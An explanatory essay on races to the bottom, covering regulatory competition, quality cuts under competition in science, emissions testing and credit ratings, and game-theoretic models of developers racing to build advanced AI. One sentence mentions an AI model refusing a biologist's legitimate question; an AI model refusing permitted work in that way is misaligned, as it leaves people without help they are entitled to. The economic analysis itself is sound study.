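Exhaust rules got stricter while company law got looser mainly because businesses had to give up more to escape the exhaust rules. A New York company could avoid New York's charter rules by filing papers in New Jersey, and keep its offices and customers. A carmaker can avoid California's exhaust rules only by giving up its Californian customers. The upward pressure on standards is also stronger for rules about products than for rules about how they are made, because an inspector can measure a car's exhaust but can't tell from the car how the factory treated its workers.

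### How often do governments race?

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labor law, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. They argue that a race occurs only if businesses move across borders because of differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They find that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances". More often, domestic politics produces different standards in different places. When rules do become more alike, it is usually because governments have deliberately harmonised them or copied each other.

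A state may weaken its pollution rules because its own voters want it to, or to please a local industry that was never going to leave, rather than to compete with other states for business. In those cases, a federal minimum standard designed to stop competition between states would address the wrong cause.

There is more evidence of a race in research on labor standards. Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries compete over their treatment of workers, mainly by weakening enforcement of labor laws rather than changing the laws. The pattern was stronger outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The type of competition also seems to matter. Mosley and Uno found weaker collective bargaining rights in countries that were more open to trade, but stronger rights where there was more foreign direct investment, such as a foreign company building a factory. This may be because a buyer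 of cheap shirts can change suppliers quickly, while a company that has built a factory is committed for years.

If governments compete through lax enforcement, a comparison of their written laws could miss the race entirely. For example, South American countries that want foreign investment in hydroelectric dams all require environmental impact assessments. But in some cases the assessment comes only after the government has approved the dam, when it can hardly stop the project.

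It is also difficult to tell a race to the bottom from other kinds of interaction. If two neighboring countries weaken their labor inspections in the same year, they may be competing for factories, copying each other, or saving money in the same recession. One useful check is to compare how a government responds when competitors loosen their standards and when they tighten them. In a race to the bottom, it should respond strongly to loosening and weakly, if at all, to tightening. A government that raises its standards as readily as it lowers them to match competitors is doing something else, perhaps imitating them or taking part in a strategic rivalry, where a few parties watch and respond to one another's moves.

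Competition over corporate taxes shows how hard it can be to maintain a minimum standard without a higher authority. In July 2021, 130 countries backed a plan for a global minimum rate. Janet Yellen, then the US Treasury Secretary, said that decades of competitive tax cuts had been a "global race to the bottom". In January 2025, under a new president, the United States withdrew. No authority can impose a minimum standard on Congress the way Congress can impose one on Delaware.

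### From governments to companies

Winter's argument applies to AI developers when customers or investors can foresee a harm and will bear it themselves, such as a leak of their own data. But they don't demand a discount for the risk that a model might help a criminal attack someone else, so this mechanism does little to prevent harm to third parties.

The California effect should also apply to AI, but more to some safeguards than to others. If one large market requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, they need to do most of that work only once, and customers everywhere benefit. A filter on the model's answers is less likely to spread to other markets, because a developer can turn it on for one country and leave it off for the rest at almost no extra cost.

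Developers may also keep some safeguards to avoid provoking the government above them, which is the reason Roe gives in Delaware's case. The labor research is a reason to compare what developers do with what they have promised, since a company under pressure could leave its published safety policy unchanged but give its testers less time.

Other parts of the theory do not apply to AI developers. In Oates and Schwab's model, the result is efficient because voters live with the pollution they allow. A developer's customers and shareholders are a small part of the public that its AI models could harm, and the public has no vote in the company. There are also only a few frontier developers, so economic models that assume many small competitors are a poor guide to their behavior.

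The rarity of races to the bottom between governments is also weak evidence about AI developers. Moving a factory to another country is expensive, and lighter regulation is seldom a good enough reason to move. An AI developer's customers can usually change suppliers more easily, though switching costs hold some of them back. A state that loses a factory can also compete for the next one, whereas a developer may think it has only one chance if it expects the first company to build a much more capable model to keep its lead. Such a developer has a reason to cut safeguards that doesn't apply to a state competing for factories.

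## When do competing firms and researchers cut quality or safety?

AI developers compete for customers and for the rewards of being first, so firms and scientists are a closer comparison than governments. Economists have measured how competition affects quality in several such settings, and found that it lowered standards in some and raised them in at least one.

### Two theories of hidden quality

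In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to describe a market in which good products disappear because buyers can't recognize them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the cars on offer are sound, worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to the owner, and half are faulty, worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to the owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so only faulty cars remain, and once buyers realize this the price falls to $4,000. The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding how much care to take. If care costs money and customers can't see it, a careful firm can't charge more than a careless one to cover the expense.

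Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler were more hopeful in 1981. Customers may not be able to judge quality before they buy, but they often discover it afterwards, and then they can take their business elsewhere. Suppose a firm earns an extra profit of q a year for as long as customers trust it, and discounts future income at a rate r. It will keep its quality up if

q / r > G

where G is what it would gain by cheating once. A firm with an extra profit of $2 million a year and a discount rate of 10% has $20 million to lose, so it won't cheat for $15 million.

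Competition affects this calculation in two ways. It lets unhappy customers switch to a rival, which makes the threat real, but it also reduces the profit the firm stands to lose. If new rivals halve the extra profit to $1 million a year, the firm has only $10 million to lose, and cheating becomes profitable.

Customers also have to find out that the firm cut quality. If they do so with probability d, the condition becomes dq / r > G. With the original profit of $2 million and a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery, the firm's expected loss is just $200,000. Reputation can therefore protect customers from shoddy work that they soon notice, but it does very little to protect them from a danger that is rarely visible.

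Andrei Shleifer argued in 2004 that competition can also spread conduct that most people condemn, such as child labor and bribery, even when no one is unusually greedy. A firm that employs children can undercut one that doesn't, so owners who dislike the practice have to adopt it or lose business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites this and later theoretical work for the idea that a monopoly can be less corrupt than a market with two firms. Shleifer thought that competition makes societies richer in the long run and that richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical behavior, so he didn't conclude that competition was bad overall. That defence is stronger where the harm is gradual than where a single accident could be irreversible.

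### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most are eager to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025) chose this field for *Race to the Bottom* because it has unusually good records of how well each scientist did the work.

Their model has two scientists with the same idea. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started, and then how long to let the work mature. More time produces better work but increases the risk that the other scientist publishes first. A scientist who has started chooses the time m that gives the largest value of

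e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

P is the project's potential, its value if she did it perfectly. Q(m) is the share of that potential she achieves, which rises with time but more and more slowly. π is her chance of finishing first, which falls the longer she takes. Whoever finishes first gets a share a of the credit, and the other gets a smaller share b. The first term discounts later rewards.

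Suppose a researcher could achieve 70% of a project's potential in six months or 90% in a year. Working alone, and ignoring any discount for delay, she would take the year. Now suppose she has a rival, and her chance of finishing first is 90% if she stops at six months and 40% if she takes the year. If coming second earns half the credit, stopping at six months is worth 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.665 of the potential. Taking the year is worth 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.63, so she stops at six months. If coming second earned 80% of the credit, six months would be worth about 0.69 and the year about 0.79, so she would take the year.

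The model predicts that scientists will do their lowest-quality work on the most promising projects. These projects offer more credit, so more scientists try to start them, and each has more reason to fear a rival.

Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that grew from 7 structures in 1971 to nearly 150,000 by 2018. They analyzed 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. The archive calculates or checks several measures of quality itself, so scientists can't inflate them, and the study combined three of these into an index:

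- Resolution measures how fine a detail the X-ray data can show.
- R-free measures how well the scientist's model of the protein fits data that she set aside while building it.
- Ramachandran outliers are implausible angles in the protein's backbone, which are usually mistakes.

Hill and Stein estimated a project's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite the structure. They based the prediction only on facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein comes from and how many papers already discussed the protein. They measured working time from the day a scientist collected her X-ray data to the day she deposited the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the slowest part.

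About 6% of structures at the 10th percentile of potential were in a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited its own version when the first team's came out. At the 90th percentile, the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher. Scientists also finished structures at the 90th percentile about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins may be harder to solve, but difficulty seems to explain only part of the quality gap. Adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecule shrinks the gap by only about a tenth. A better check uses structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map a wide variety of proteins. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the quality of their structures would fall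 just as steeply as proteins become more important. It falls less steeply, and the difference suggests that competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviation gap. On unpromising proteins, where there is little to race for, the genomics groups and other scientists produce structures of about equal quality. The genomics groups tend to work on simpler proteins, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the whole pattern is hard to explain without competition.

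Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that was very unlikely to have a rival, and others to imagine one that was very likely to. The first group expected to spend 17 months on the project, and the second 11. But the second group's score for checks such as repeating key experiments was only 3.4% lower. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. Perhaps scientists in a hurry save time mostly in ways other than skipping checks, or perhaps they don't like to admit skipping them.

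The lost quality matters more to drug designers, who need detailed structures, than to scientists who only want to know what a protein does and can often use a rough one. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss a common resolution threshold. Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the loss by solving the same proteins again, but they usually had to start from a new crystal, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear.

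Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They get the low figure by assuming $80,000 for each of the 18,963 repeat structures that met their strictest definition of an improvement, and the high figure by assuming $160,000 for each of the 54,816 repeats of any kind. The high figure is difficult to accept as a cost of racing, because more than 30,000 of those repeats did not count as improvements in quality. Even the low figure exceeds the roughly $1 billion that the United States spent on its main structural-genomics programme. But competition also encourages people to work hard and share results early, so these totals do not show that science would be better off with less of it.

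The field once had a custom that limited the rush. When a scientist announced that she had crystallized a protein, others usually left her to solve its structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Some journals now promise not to penalize a paper because a rival published a similar one shortly before. In the model, this raises the reward for coming second. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a 2021 policy brief by the same two economists, also suggests public funding for collaborative projects in which the whole group shares the credit.

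### When customers want lower standards

Competition can lower standards even when nobody is trying to be first. Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million emissions tests that 11,423 garages and other private facilities in New York State carried out from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing cars that should have failed. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and a loyal customer's repairs could be worth more than $2,000 a year.

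Each additional garage within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, this means garages passed about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect shrank with each new rival but continued up to the sixth.

Several findings suggest that garages cheated. Garages that tested only the vehicles of a police force, university or utility did not become more lenient when they had more neighbors, presumably because they had no customers to lose. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose tests were easier to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but the car must then be driven for a while before its computer completes all its self-checks. New York allowed two incomplete self-checks for models from 2000 or earlier and only one for newer models, which made this kind of cheating easier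 with older cars. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones. Competition made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched garages.

Still, competition explains only part of the problem. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. One more rival nearby raises that share only slightly. Much of the damage probably comes from letting drivers choose and pay their own inspectors, and competition makes it somewhat worse. The cheating continued under active supervision: the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. A better test might help more than a less competitive market. In a laboratory study, allowing one incomplete check instead of two halved the opportunity for fraud.

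Carmakers have cheated on emissions as well. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of several carmakers that linked fiercer competition to more cheating. The study measured competition partly by counting how many similar models a buyer could choose instead.

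### When the seller pays for the grade

A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to default, and investors can read the rating for free. The company wants a high rating because it can then borrow more cheaply, but investors want an accurate one. For a long time, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined how their ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, grew.

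In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew unevenly across industries, which makes a comparison possible. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, it rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

Where Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond prices and worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low (at the 25th percentile), companies that Standard & Poor's rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high (at the 75th), they were 2.2 times as likely.

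Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. This counts against the explanation that defaults in those industries were hard to predict anyway. Their result may not be final, because a later paper, which *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* cites, re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share.

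One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is close to Klein and Leffler's theory. An agency's reputation for accuracy brings it future business, and that business is worth less once it has to share the market with a strong competitor, so q in the formula above fell. Also, d was already small, because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, which makes investors slow to learn that an agency has become too generous.

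### Where competition raised standards

In 2006 the National Health Service in England began offering patients a choice of hospitals for planned treatment. The government set the prices, so hospitals could earn more by attracting patients but couldn't attract them by charging less. In a 2013 study, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals with many alternatives nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the change. Death rates after heart attacks fell more where there was more competition. Patients there also had shorter stays, and the hospitals did not spend more on treating them.

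Comparing changes over time removes the effect of lasting differences between hospitals, such as those between city and rural ones, but not the effect of anything else that changed in cities in those years. People having heart attacks rarely choose their hospital, so heart attack deaths most likely fell because hospitals competing for other patients improved their care in general.

### What decides the direction

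New York's garages also had fixed prices and customers who could go elsewhere, yet competition made them worse at testing emissions. In both cases, competition pushed providers towards what their customers wanted. Patients want good treatment and suffer if they don't get it, while drivers want a certificate and share the harm from their exhaust fumes with everyone else.

Making quality visible solves less of the problem than Akerlof's theory might suggest. It helps if the people who see the quality want it to be high and can influence the seller. Drivers could find out which garages were lenient, and this gave them a reason to choose those garages. Investors wanted accurate ratings, but the companies paying the rating agencies did not necessarily.

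Scientists rushed their work on protein structures even though anyone could look up how good a structure was, because so much of the credit went to whoever published first. People may accept a visible loss of quality if a large enough reward depends on speed.

Frontier AI most resembles the English hospitals when its faults are ones that users notice. A programmer whose AI model keeps breaking working code will probably find out soon, and is both harmed by the fault and paying for the model. Competition should give the developer a reason to fix the problem, as long as AI customers reward reliability and safety in practice. The developer might still release a flawed model to be first and repair it later, but it risks losing customers if the repair takes too long.

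Rare catastrophic harm from AI is more like the pollution that emissions tests are meant to limit, because most of it falls on people other than the customer. The customer may even prefer a less cautious developer. If one model refuses to answer a biologist's legitimate question, she can try another, much as a driver whose car fails an emissions test can try another garage.

The credit rating agencies are a better guide to how slowly the market would notice weak safeguards. A developer may go years without a catastrophe whether its safeguards are weak or strong, so a good record is poor evidence that they are strong. Standards can also fall in a market with only a few competitors. Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of ratings declined as a third agency grew.

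The AI case is more worrying than these comparisons suggest, for two reasons. A frontier developer has both the scientists' reason to hurry and the garages' reason to be lenient. Also, biologists could repair most of the damage from rushed work by solving the protein's structure again, at about $120,000 each time, but a later, more careful AI model would not undo a catastrophe that an earlier one had caused.

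## What do models of a race to build advanced AI first predict?

In most models of an AI race, the first developer to build a very advanced AI takes most of the reward, and if that AI is unsafe, everyone suffers, including the developers who lost. That is harsher than the race to publish protein structures, where biologists got some credit for coming second and could enter another race if they lost.

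In several models of this kind, rivals who all fear a disaster may still take more risk than they would if they could decide together. The models differ on whether extra competitors increase the danger and whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, mostly because they rest on different assumptions.

### How safe will the winner be?

The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, because the other teams never finish.

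A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, it gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the second team has two options:

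- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and its success is worth 1 − e to the second team, which therefore expects s(1 − e).
- It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which cancels out the leader's advantage. It then wins, and expects about s − Δ.

The second team will leave the leader alone if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which rearranges to s ≤ Δ / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it chooses

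s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

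Teams could reach this point gradually. In the second example, if both start at complete safety, the leader would win. The second team gets nothing from losing, so it cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and moves ahead. The leader then cuts its own safety slightly to get back in front, the second team cuts again, and they continue until the second team has no safety left to cut and the leader is at 0.2.

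In this model, a developer's "enmity" is how bad it considers losing the race compared with a disaster, so a company can have a lot of it without disliking anyone. Executives who think a disaster could kill everyone should find even bankruptcy mild by comparison, so their enmity should be low. Executives who think only about their company's share price, which can't fall below zero, may find losing the race almost as bad as a disaster. The model therefore implies that developers who take the danger seriously should race less hard.

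### Do more competitors make it worse?

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely in this model, because the best two teams tend to be closer in capability. With n teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, the average gap between the best two is μ / (n + 1). If μ and enmity are both 1, the winner's average safety is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

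Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that risk rises with the number of firms. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, which they divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

A likely reason is that a firm's safety work helps only if that firm wins. Armstrong and colleagues show how this works in a version of their model where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to a safe rival. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

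se / μ = 1 / n

so each team's safety is μ / (en), or 1 if that is more than 1. With μ and e at 1, it is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five. Adding rivals leaves the gain from a cut unchanged but makes the cost smaller, because each team is less likely to be the one whose safety counts.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), which shares an author with the 2026 model, reaches the opposite conclusion, that two competitors are the worst case and adding more reduces the danger.

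In that model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its AI. A less restricted AI is more powerful and so more likely to win, but an AI causes a catastrophe for everyone if its freedom exceeds some unknown level. Every player uses its AI, so the chance of catastrophe depends on the least restricted one.

If player A's AI is less restricted than player B's, B can loosen its restrictions to match A's without adding to the danger, because A has already created that danger. Matching A raises B's chance of winning, so B does it. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restrictions, even if some care far more about safety than others. That level depends only on the most reckless player, the one who values winning most relative to avoiding a catastrophe, because if that player would gain by loosening further, it does, and the others follow.

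Developers make a version of this argument when they say that holding back alone would make nobody safer. The argument works only if the rival's AI is as dangerous as their own would become.

Polborn gives an example in which the risk rises in proportion as restrictions loosen. The probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then

1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N) / (απ)])

N is the number of players, π is the most reckless player's gain from winning divided by its loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly the contest favors the more powerful AI. If π is 0.1 and α is 3, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players and 6.1% with three. A developer with no rivals would take no risk, because it wins whatever it does. If π is still 0.1 but α is 30, an AI that is 10% more powerful than its only rival wins about 95% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe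 with two players rises to 42%. So even players who fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win can be very reckless if a small advantage usually decides the contest.

(With more players, the formula slightly understates the risk, because it rules out only small changes in restrictions. For five players and an α of 3 it gives 4.5%, but at that level one player would gain by loosening its restrictions by about a third. Nobody would gain from a change once the risk is about 4.7%.)

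In Polborn's model, players are more careful when they have more rivals. A little extra power is then less likely to decide who wins, so a player gains less from recklessness, but the expected harm to itself from causing a catastrophe is almost as great. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a losing team's weak safety does it no harm.

The effect of a new competitor therefore depends partly on where the danger comes from. If one laboratory will build a decisive AI and the others will then stop, more laboratories probably mean more danger. If several developers will each release AI models capable of causing a catastrophe, Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth. But Polborn's result about the number of competitors assumes that the most reckless one stays the same. A newcomer more reckless than anyone already in the race could still raise the risk, and each new entrant increases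 the chance of getting one.

### Why race for something that isn't worth winning?

Some AI executives warn that their technology could be catastrophic while spending billions of dollars to build it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model how executives could sincerely do both. In their model, as more firms join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

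For example, suppose (with invented figures) that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every firm 20, whether or not it took part. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, achieving AGI is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If fierce competition raises the chance to 40%, achieving AGI is worth 6 − 8, or −2, and a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if another firm is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects −8, which is worse than winning at −2. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe either way, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

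This reasoning is weaker for a firm whose own participation adds much to the danger. With five equal firms in the example, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.2 × 6 − 8, or −6.8. If one firm's departure would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 30%, staying out would be worth −6, so the firm should leave. The claim that the race will go on without a firm is more plausible for a minor competitor than for a leading developer, whose releases push everyone else to hurry.

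The same critical size matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below that size. In a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can use them for safety work as well as faster development. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A publicly funded project that puts safety before speed could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

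A firm can also gain by committing to a slower, safer approach if its rivals believe it. They should respond by slowing down too, according to UChicago Harris. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can gain from such a commitment even if it loses the race. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that makes no commitment chooses a safety of 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2. If it could bind itself to complete safety, the second team would win with a safety of just under 0.9. The former leader would then get about 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), more than twice its expected payoff without the commitment.

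A weak commitment reduces safety, though. If the leader bound itself to a safety of 0.25, the second team would win with a safety of about 0.15, lower than if the leader had promised nothing. The commitment also has to be hard to break, because once the second team has settled just below 0.9, the leader could win by cutting its own safety slightly.

The economist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support regulation for similar reasons, so it can be in a firm's interest both to race and to ask for rules.

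### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know least about capabilities, including their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows every team's.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

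This ordering does not always hold. Having no information is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with no information, 67% with public information and 78% with private information. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it under private information. With the same enmity and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because it is less likely that every team is weak.

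These results are about knowing how capable rivals are, so they give developers no reason to hide their safety tests. They do suggest a downside to publicizing how close a race is. However, developers can't hide much about a model once they have released it, because anyone can then test it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, danger always falls as the lead grows, until the leader is completely safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that this isn't always so in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a preliminary draft about rival states. In each period, two states choose whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker, safer one. Their knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and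 losing the race reduces the loser's by e, which is always less than 1.

If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits. The danger then increases if it catches up, because it now has something to gain from deploying. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles, because it is too far behind to win safely but close enough to win by cutting corners. Its gamble may push the leader to take more risk as well. In this case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

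The two models differ because the top-scoring team always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The second team's willingness to cut corners forces the leader to cut corners too, but the second team never builds anything. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a team that is behind sometimes wins or causes the disaster itself. Their model seems closer to AI development, where a developer in second or third place can still release a dangerous model.

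Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the states' choices depend on the chance that deploying the most powerful available version causes a disaster. If this chance is above about 20%, both states may be willing to wait while one is ahead, and to use a weaker version with a 5% risk if they draw level. If it is below about 17%, each state deploys the most powerful version it has, whether it is ahead, behind or level. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to take much greater risks than before.

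Past that point, further safety improvements reduce the danger. They are more likely to help when enmity is high, because very hostile states are already willing to use the riskier versions. So safety research is most likely to backfire when rivals are cautious.

### When is it better to take the risk?

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when developers should be stopped from taking risks and when they should be left alone. In their basic model, two developers race through a series of steps, earning a little at each one, with a large prize at the end. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions. An unsafe developer moves faster, at speed s, and pays nothing for precautions, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

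The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing well rather than calculate their best move. The aim is to find which behavior spreads through the population.

When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Let each of two safe developers earn 1 per unit of time. Han and colleagues' payoffs are then roughly these:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
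|---|---|---|
| Safe developer gets | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer gets | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

If an unsafe developer competes with a safe one and has no setback, it takes the whole prize instead of half and gets it s times as fast. Two unsafe developers share the prize but still get it sooner than two safe ones would.

Developers are better off if all are safe when 1 is greater than s(1 − p), which means

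p > 1 − 1/s

For safe behavior to spread, it has to do better when a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent. This requires 1 + 0 to be greater than 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They divide the possible levels of risk into three zones:

- Above 0.78, setbacks are so likely that safe behavior spreads without any regulation.
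- Between 0.33 and 0.78, all developers would prefer that everyone be safe, but unsafe behavior spreads. At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe developers get 1 each and two unsafe ones get 0.6 each, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 1.2.
- Below 0.33, unsafe behavior spreads and all developers are better off for it.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in the middle zone and could do harm in the lowest one. But they count only effects on the developers, not on the public. The thresholds for a short race don't change when they assume that a setback also hurts the other developers.

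The lowest zone shrinks quickly when harm to the public is included. Suppose a setback does 2 units of harm to the public, on the scale where a safe developer earns 1. Unsafe development by everyone is then better overall only if 1.5(1 − p) − 2p is greater than 1, which requires a risk below about 0.14. Developers don't bear this harm, so unsafe behavior still spreads at any risk up to 0.78. Regulation would therefore help at risks between about 0.14 and 0.78, a wider range than the developers' own payoffs suggest.

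In a long race, the final prize is too distant to matter much, and developers can end up taking too little risk rather than too much. In Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe developer has some chance of being found out at each step, and if caught it earns nothing for that step. With their figures for costs and earnings, a 50% chance of detection and a 20% risk of a setback, two safe developers get 1 each and two unsafe ones get 1.2 each. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets only 0.96, so safe behavior spreads even though both would earn more if both took the risk. Han and colleagues would encourage faster, riskier development in this case, but again, this follows only if the setbacks do little harm to anyone else.

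Developers can also punish each other in a long race. In one of the model's strategies, a developer starts out safe and then copies what its opponent did in the previous step. This works well when there are many steps left, but in a short race the unsafe developer may collect the prize before retaliation hurts it much.

It is unclear which race AI developers are in. A company selling subscriptions to programmers is in a long race and earns revenue at every step. A company that expects to build an AI that can improve itself within a few years may think it is in a short one. The same company can believe both, and its safeguards may depend on which belief guides a particular decision.

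### What happens when the assumptions change?

| Model | Who gets the prize? | Who suffers from a disaster? | Does safety slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One winner | Everyone | Yes, it lowers a team's score |
| Han and colleagues | The first to finish, though developers also share earnings at each step | The unsafe developer, or all racers in a variant | Yes, and it costs money |
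| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The first to reach AGI | Everyone | Yes, both use the same resources |
| Polborn | One winner, or all players in unequal shares | Everyone | No, but it makes the AI less powerful |
| Stafford and colleagues | One winner | Both states | Yes, through waiting or using a weaker version |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race can disappear if losers also do well. A loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a larger second prize means lower enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 if the loser gets half of what the winner gets, which makes enmity 0.5. If the loser gets 80%, enmity is 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe.

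A race can still be dangerous when it has several winners. Polborn's equations are the same whether one player takes the whole prize or each gets a share. The danger depends on how much a slightly more powerful AI adds to a player's share. A market with three profitable developers could still be dangerous if customers switch quickly to whichever has the best model.

Private risk changes more of the results. If a catastrophe harmed only the developer that caused it, a firm could avoid the danger by staying out, so firms wouldn't race for an AGI with a negative expected value. Polborn's players would no longer have to choose the same restrictions either, because a cautious developer that loosened its own to match a rival's would be taking on a new danger. (They may also differ if a more powerful AI costs more to build, since players who care much less about winning won't pay for it.)

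In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader would also be safer in many cases if a disaster ruined only the team that caused it and left the other no worse off than if it had lost the race. With an enmity of 0.5, the second team would then be sure of getting 0.5 if it held back, so the leader, still 0.2 ahead, could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.7 before the second team would gain by undercutting it. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.2, because the second team would get nothing from holding back.

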